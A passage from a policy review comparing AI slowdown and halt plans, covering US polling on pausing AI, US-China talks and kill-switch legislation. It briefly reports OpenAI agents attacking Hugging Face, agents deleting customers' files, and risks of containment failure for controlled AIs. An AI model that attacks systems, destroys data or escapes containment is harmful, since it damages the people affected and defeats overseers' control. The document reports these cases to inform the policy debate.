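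One halt supporter would go further than MIRI and destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them, which might give governments 10 to 20 years to revive a failed deal. One of Plan A's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country a much greater advantage if few other chips existed. The halt supporter answered that spies would probably discover a project using hidden chips, and that countries serious enough to destroy their own factories would probably bomb it. A contributor to the scenario suggested a middle course of letting algorithms improve but severely restricting the supply of chips, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

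The two sides also disagree about whether AIs close to human level can do trustworthy safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, which many capable AIs could do in a few years. Many halt supporters share MIRI's worry that AIs capable of this would already be too dangerous. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the world could keep millions of AIs at top human level for years without accidentally producing superintelligence.

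Even good containment methods would have to work nearly everywhere. If two dozen companies each had a 1% chance a year of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 70%. One failure need not be a disaster, since the plan has several layers of security, but a halt would avoid the risk. The defender of Plan A was not sure that controlled AIs would be useful enough, and said that if they weren't, governments could halt development and try to enhance human intelligence. But by then governments would have many more chips to control and much more capable AIs to contain.

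This debate depended less than the wider one on how bad a Chinese superintelligence would be. The defender expected it to be worse than one built by a democracy, but would make concessions to China if doing so made alignment more likely to succeed. Supporters of a halt also have to cooperate with China. The question mainly separates the defender and supporters of a halt from people who want the United States to win.

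The defender also complained that MIRI's plan gave no way to end the halt. A halt supporter replied that the plan's international body could approve new training when researchers produced credible safety cases, and saw no clearer exit in Plan A. The defender thought this would amount to adopting Plan A later, with less safety research done in the meantime. The two plans become more alike once training resumes. The AI Futures Project's preferred version of a halt lasts at least three to five years and then lets AI advance more slowly than under Plan A. Whoever decides when to resume would still need a standard of proof, including whether strong containment is enough or the AI itself must be trustworthy.

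The halt supporter doubted that a halt would be much harder to achieve politically than Plan A. Governments would have to start with the easier steps under either plan, and once they had done everything in Plan A, a halt would need only two or three more. The supporter found it strange to assume that those would be impossible. The defender conceded most of this, saying that a halt was probably a little harder to achieve. Even that was unclear, the defender added, because people who dislike technology might prefer a halt to a plan that automates much of the economy.

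The argument is strongest for the year when all training has stopped, because governments would then have inspections in place and could decline to raise the ceiling. It weakens once companies have built huge new data centres and citizens have come to rely on the income from them, because a halt would mean taking away what they already have. Other halt supporters think their plan is easier from the start, since "do not train new models" is a simpler rule than a ceiling that officials must keep adjusting.

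*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the chance of a great future at 95% after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% after ten years under a crude cap on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% figure assumes that the deal survives. If the deal has a 50% chance of failing, and failure leaves the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the chance of a great future falls to about 58%. A failure that left both countries with more chips could be worse than no deal.

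### The citizen's dividend

AIs at top human level would soon be able to do most white-collar work. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the American government would support people who lose their jobs by paying every citizen a dividend, funded partly by auctioning permits for scarce automation capacity. The government would tie the dividend to the growth of computing power. In the scenario, the dividend grows eightfold each year, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after an adjustment for the collapse in the price of most goods. Few economists would regard this as a normal forecast, and the adjustment makes it hard to say what the money would buy.

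Growth this fast would create its own arms race. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one is nine times what it was at the start. The two countries would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both would monitor.

One commenter on Alexander's post expects that if AI takes all the jobs, everyone will be poor and dependent on the government. A dividend anywhere near as large as the authors expect would prevent the poverty, but it would make people more dependent. People who live on a state payment have less power over their government than people who can withhold their labour.

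### Whether growth would win over accelerationists

Alexander believes that this wealth could win over the people most hostile to a slowdown. He imagines the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen complaining about the delay, then getting faster growth than they had hoped for and a cure for cancer in 2035 instead of 2050. He admits that the plan's appeal to accelerationists is a coincidence.

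Alexander's argument works best on people who want rapid progress but do not expect superintelligence soon. If they accept the scenario's forecasts, they would get more growth under Plan A than they expected without it. But many of them will reject the forecasts and see the plan as accepting definite restrictions in return for speculative wealth. Alexander says none of this matters much if AI brings only a few modest inventions, but it would matter to a company that had lost a year of training and moved its chips to an inspected data centre.

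People who do expect superintelligence by 2030, and think it will be safe, have a different reason to refuse. Suppose it could cure most diseases by 2031. If the world waited until 2035 instead, about 3% of its population would die during those four years at the current rate. By the rule of thumb in Bostrom's model, the delay would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about three percentage points. An accelerationist who puts the total risk at 1% would still want to race, however large the dividend.

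The timing is also awkward, because training stops in 2029 or 2030 but the first dividend arrives in 2033, after another presidential election. A halt supporter commenting on the scenario guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50% as large as dismantling the chip industry would. A co-author expects a milder reaction, since investors would also see a good chance that progress would soon resume. A government might have to pay people earlier, from ordinary taxes, to keep the deal popular until the growth begins.

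### Objections that money cannot answer

Wealth does not settle which country leads in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, because those governments could use the technology for repression and to change the balance of power. Under Plan A, however, Chinese companies would catch up. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

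Alexander answers doubts about trust by saying that the two countries would not need to trust each other, because each could inspect the other. Inspections can show that a rival is keeping to the ceiling, but they do not give a government a reason to surrender its lead. China might also see no need for a deal. The authors expect it to sign because it is losing the race, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at only about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity production. One of the authors accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more. The deal may therefore be easiest to reach when neither side is sure who is winning.

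Privacy is another objection that a larger dividend would not remove. Inspectors would have physical access to the data centres that run nearly all AI, and by the 2030s people might use AI for almost everything. According to the same critique, the plan would reserve the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s worldwide for consumers with a firm guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. Up to 100 million more could run with a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. An author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. Those changes would weaken the plan only slightly and answer much of the objection, although a later government could reverse them.

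Other critics object to planning so far ahead. Séb Krier argues that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes him, calls this the opposite of the truth and says that governments should change the pace as they learn more. They would do so within a system of licences and inspections, however, and an accelerationist may object to that system even if it produced more growth than a free market.

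Some halt advocates reject the plan because it ends with a handover to AI. One of them, commenting on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, calls a handover in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and says that political momentum favours a halt. Someone replied that no ban on AI progress could last for millennia, so people would have to face the choice again. That is a reason to prepare for the decision, but not to make it in 2040. Alexander expects an aligned AI in control of nuclear weapons to prevent coups and wars while presidents continue to govern. But a president who could not overrule the AI on the use of force would no longer be fully in charge, and people who think humans should keep that power will object even if the AI is safe and everyone is rich. Governments could agree to the earlier stages and leave the handover out of the treaty.

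## What the public and governments have supported

Plan A and Plan S both require governments to sign a deal and voters to tolerate it for years. Polls of Americans show wide support for slowing AI down and for pausing it until a safety condition is met. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to little beyond talks.

### Stopping, slowing or carrying on

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, two of which gave respondents a full range of choices.

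| | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac University |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16–18 September | 24–27 September |
| Sample | 2,051 adults | 1,202 adults |
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

CBS asked what American companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development". Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and its first two options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". Support for stopping was two and a half times as high in the Quinnipiac poll, a gap of 18 percentage points. The margin of error for this comparison is about 4 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

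People may find it easier to support a temporary stop that exempts ordinary AI. But the polls took place a week apart, and the pollsters recruit their samples differently. To measure the effect of the condition properly, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

Quinnipiac's condition is also easy to meet, since a government institute could satisfy it by evaluating a new model, even if the institute found the model dangerous. Some of the 30% who chose "stop" might therefore accept much less than the proof of safety that PauseAI sometimes demands.

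The other three polls asked only about pace, and people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting any particular government action. In January, 59% of 1,005 registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and in early October, 71% of 1,381 registered voters gave a similar answer to The Economist and YouGov.

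### Pauses that end on a condition

Several other surveys directly measured support for a pause or ban that would last until a condition was met. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey from the summer of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published its own results that October in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, published its results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the Sanders-Casar bill.

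| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, October 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% |
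| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pause until a regulator sets rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

Support for a pause seems to depend more on the poll's question than on its sponsor. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, but it found slightly less support for a pause than Verasight did, perhaps because its question set a stricter condition. Verasight may also have raised support by telling people that "some experts have proposed" the pause.

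The AI Policy Institute's figure is probably higher partly because it asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. All three of its statements about controlling AI got at least 82% agreement. The most popular, that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, got 86% overall and 83% among Republicans. Support might be lower if people knew who would control the switch and what it would cost.

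Polls that offer only two options can also exaggerate support for caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to move quickly despite mistakes. Respondents could not choose the current pace, which 37% preferred in a CBS poll that offered it.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% an immediate pause. At least 37% must have supported both, so the survey cannot show which they would choose if they could have only one.

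These polls covered some conditions for ending a pause, but none for starting one, such as a failed test or an incident. They also didn't cover a pause that lasts only while rivals also pause. Respondents who wanted companies to continue until there is evidence of danger had no suitable answer, and may have chosen "slow down" or "keep the current pace".

Public opinion on superintelligence itself is clearer. In late October 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. If the relevant public is American, the Statement's requirement of strong public buy-in would therefore keep its ban in place for now.

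### When the question mentions China

Voters can favor caution on AI even when a poll mentions competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, about 80% preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Fox's question, by contrast, mentioned China but did not suggest that being careful would make the United States lose its lead.

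People rate safety above competition when they judge each separately. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 80% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A verified deal between the United States and China is supposed to spare people the choice between safety and competition, but none of these polls described one.

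Republicans are the most divided. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of them supported the Sanders-Casar proposal. About a week later, only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. The questions were very different, but between the two polls President Trump also rejected calls for a slowdown, which may have influenced his supporters. If so, he could persuade many of them to support a deal he negotiated himself.

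### What Washington and Beijing have done

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that month that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", as long as the United States stayed ahead of China.

China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". According to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Qi also notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

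Xi Jinping visited Washington the following week. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. After the summit, the United States nevertheless announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This arrangement resembles the secure lines between officials in the second stage of MIRI's plan but does not limit what anyone may train.

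Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that in early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone changed more than his position, since he has accepted guardrails throughout as long as they do not set the United States back against China. This leaves room for incident reports and some red lines on military use, but very little for a cap or a pause that China does not share.

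Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen, and their governments described the result differently. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government can accuse the other of breaking an agreement until both publish the same text.

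### Whether a slowdown deal is negotiable

Before the September summit, most experts doubted that Trump and Xi would agree to slow down AI. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) said both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing down and perhaps hostile to the idea. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) still warned against ruling out an agreement, noting that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

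Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave more detailed reasons in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Besides the lack of an agreed meaning for pacing, Leicht pointed out that Trump was not interested, that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the risk would be almost as high as before. Singer added that the science of verification was still at an early stage.

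Singer was more hopeful about China. He thought its refusal probably reflected its current relations with the United States, and might change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The new incident channel could help, since each government might learn from the other's accidents without waiting for its own, but only if both governments report incidents that embarrass their own companies.

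Another obstacle is what each country would have to give up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib therefore thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which the United States would give up throttling in return for pacing. A threat might lead China to negotiate, but it would also support the suspicion that a slowdown is a form of containment. Plan A avoids this by letting Chinese companies catch up, which Trump says he will not allow.

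Cold War precedents do not settle whether countries could agree to slow AI development. Senator Sanders told the Associated Press that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, Trump and Xi could reach an agreement on AI. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than those treaties. The nuclear powers could count each other's missile launchers using satellites, which cannot show what a data centre is computing.

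### Bills with a trigger or a power to stop

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to putting a triggered pause into American law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

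Under the bill described in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. An agent that deleted a customer's files by mistake might also qualify, depending on how officials interpreted "risky". In October, Frazier (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' kill-switch proposals left it dangerously unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

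The Sanders-Casar bill has no trigger, since its pause on advanced AI would start as soon as it became law. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their own promises to stop. The bill goes much further than those promises, because the companies promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and the bill would impose a pause whether or not anyone had shown that theirs were.

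After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Roll Call also reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. The ban, like the bill's definition of superintelligence, could cover models already in use.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, which did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach".

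In March, Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* explains that it would last until Congress passed a law to ensure that AI was safe and benefited Americans. Companies could keep training models on the chips they already had, so the moratorium would limit the growth of compute without stopping frontier development.

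Laws already in force require less. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. These powers cover models on the European market, not training runs. Alex Sobel's bill in Britain would let the Home Secretary stop dangerous work during development, but the government opposes it.

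### Letting a citizens' assembly decide

Under any of these measures, someone has to decide when the condition for stopping or restarting is met. Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want neither the AI companies nor national governments to set the pace. They point out that American companies and officials use competition with China as their main argument against binding rules, so a deal between the two countries would remove that argument.

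Landemore and Tang think both the companies and the countries are in a stag hunt, meaning that each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. That assurance requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who work at a company's invitation and judge it by the company's own thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly of ordinary people from around the world.

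Landemore had described how such an assembly might develop in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a proposal for a global constitution for AI:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and revise the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
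3. Local and national assemblies debate the main issues, ideally alongside referendums. Their conclusions go to a global assembly, perhaps under the United Nations, which can approve, change or replace the draft.

There is some evidence that large discussions of this kind can work. In 2022, Meta organised online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Landemore accepts that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models' own values could distort the draft. The final text would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. That may be enough for a statement of principles, but a company that wants to resume a billion-dollar training run could ignore the text.

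An assembly would also be a poor judge of some conditions. Xiyue (2026) supports citizens' assemblies in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* but does not think they are well suited to diagnosing a technical incident. An emergency may also require a decision before an assembly can discuss it properly.

These objections are weaker if the assembly sets the standard in advance and experts apply it. Suppose a technical panel estimates that a new model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and that another year of safety work would halve that chance. The panel has no special authority to say whether the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk. Before anyone trained the model, an assembly could decide how much risk to accept, and the panel could then act quickly.

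Getting the United States and China to obey a global assembly would be harder. If organisers drew 500 members at random from the world's population, about 20 would be American and nearly 90 Chinese. The US government is unlikely to let such a body decide when American companies may resume work, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. Each country could instead hold its own assembly before agreeing to raise a shared limit. That would give up Landemore's aim of independence from governments, but it would give the public a say without requiring either country to obey an assembly drawn from the whole world.
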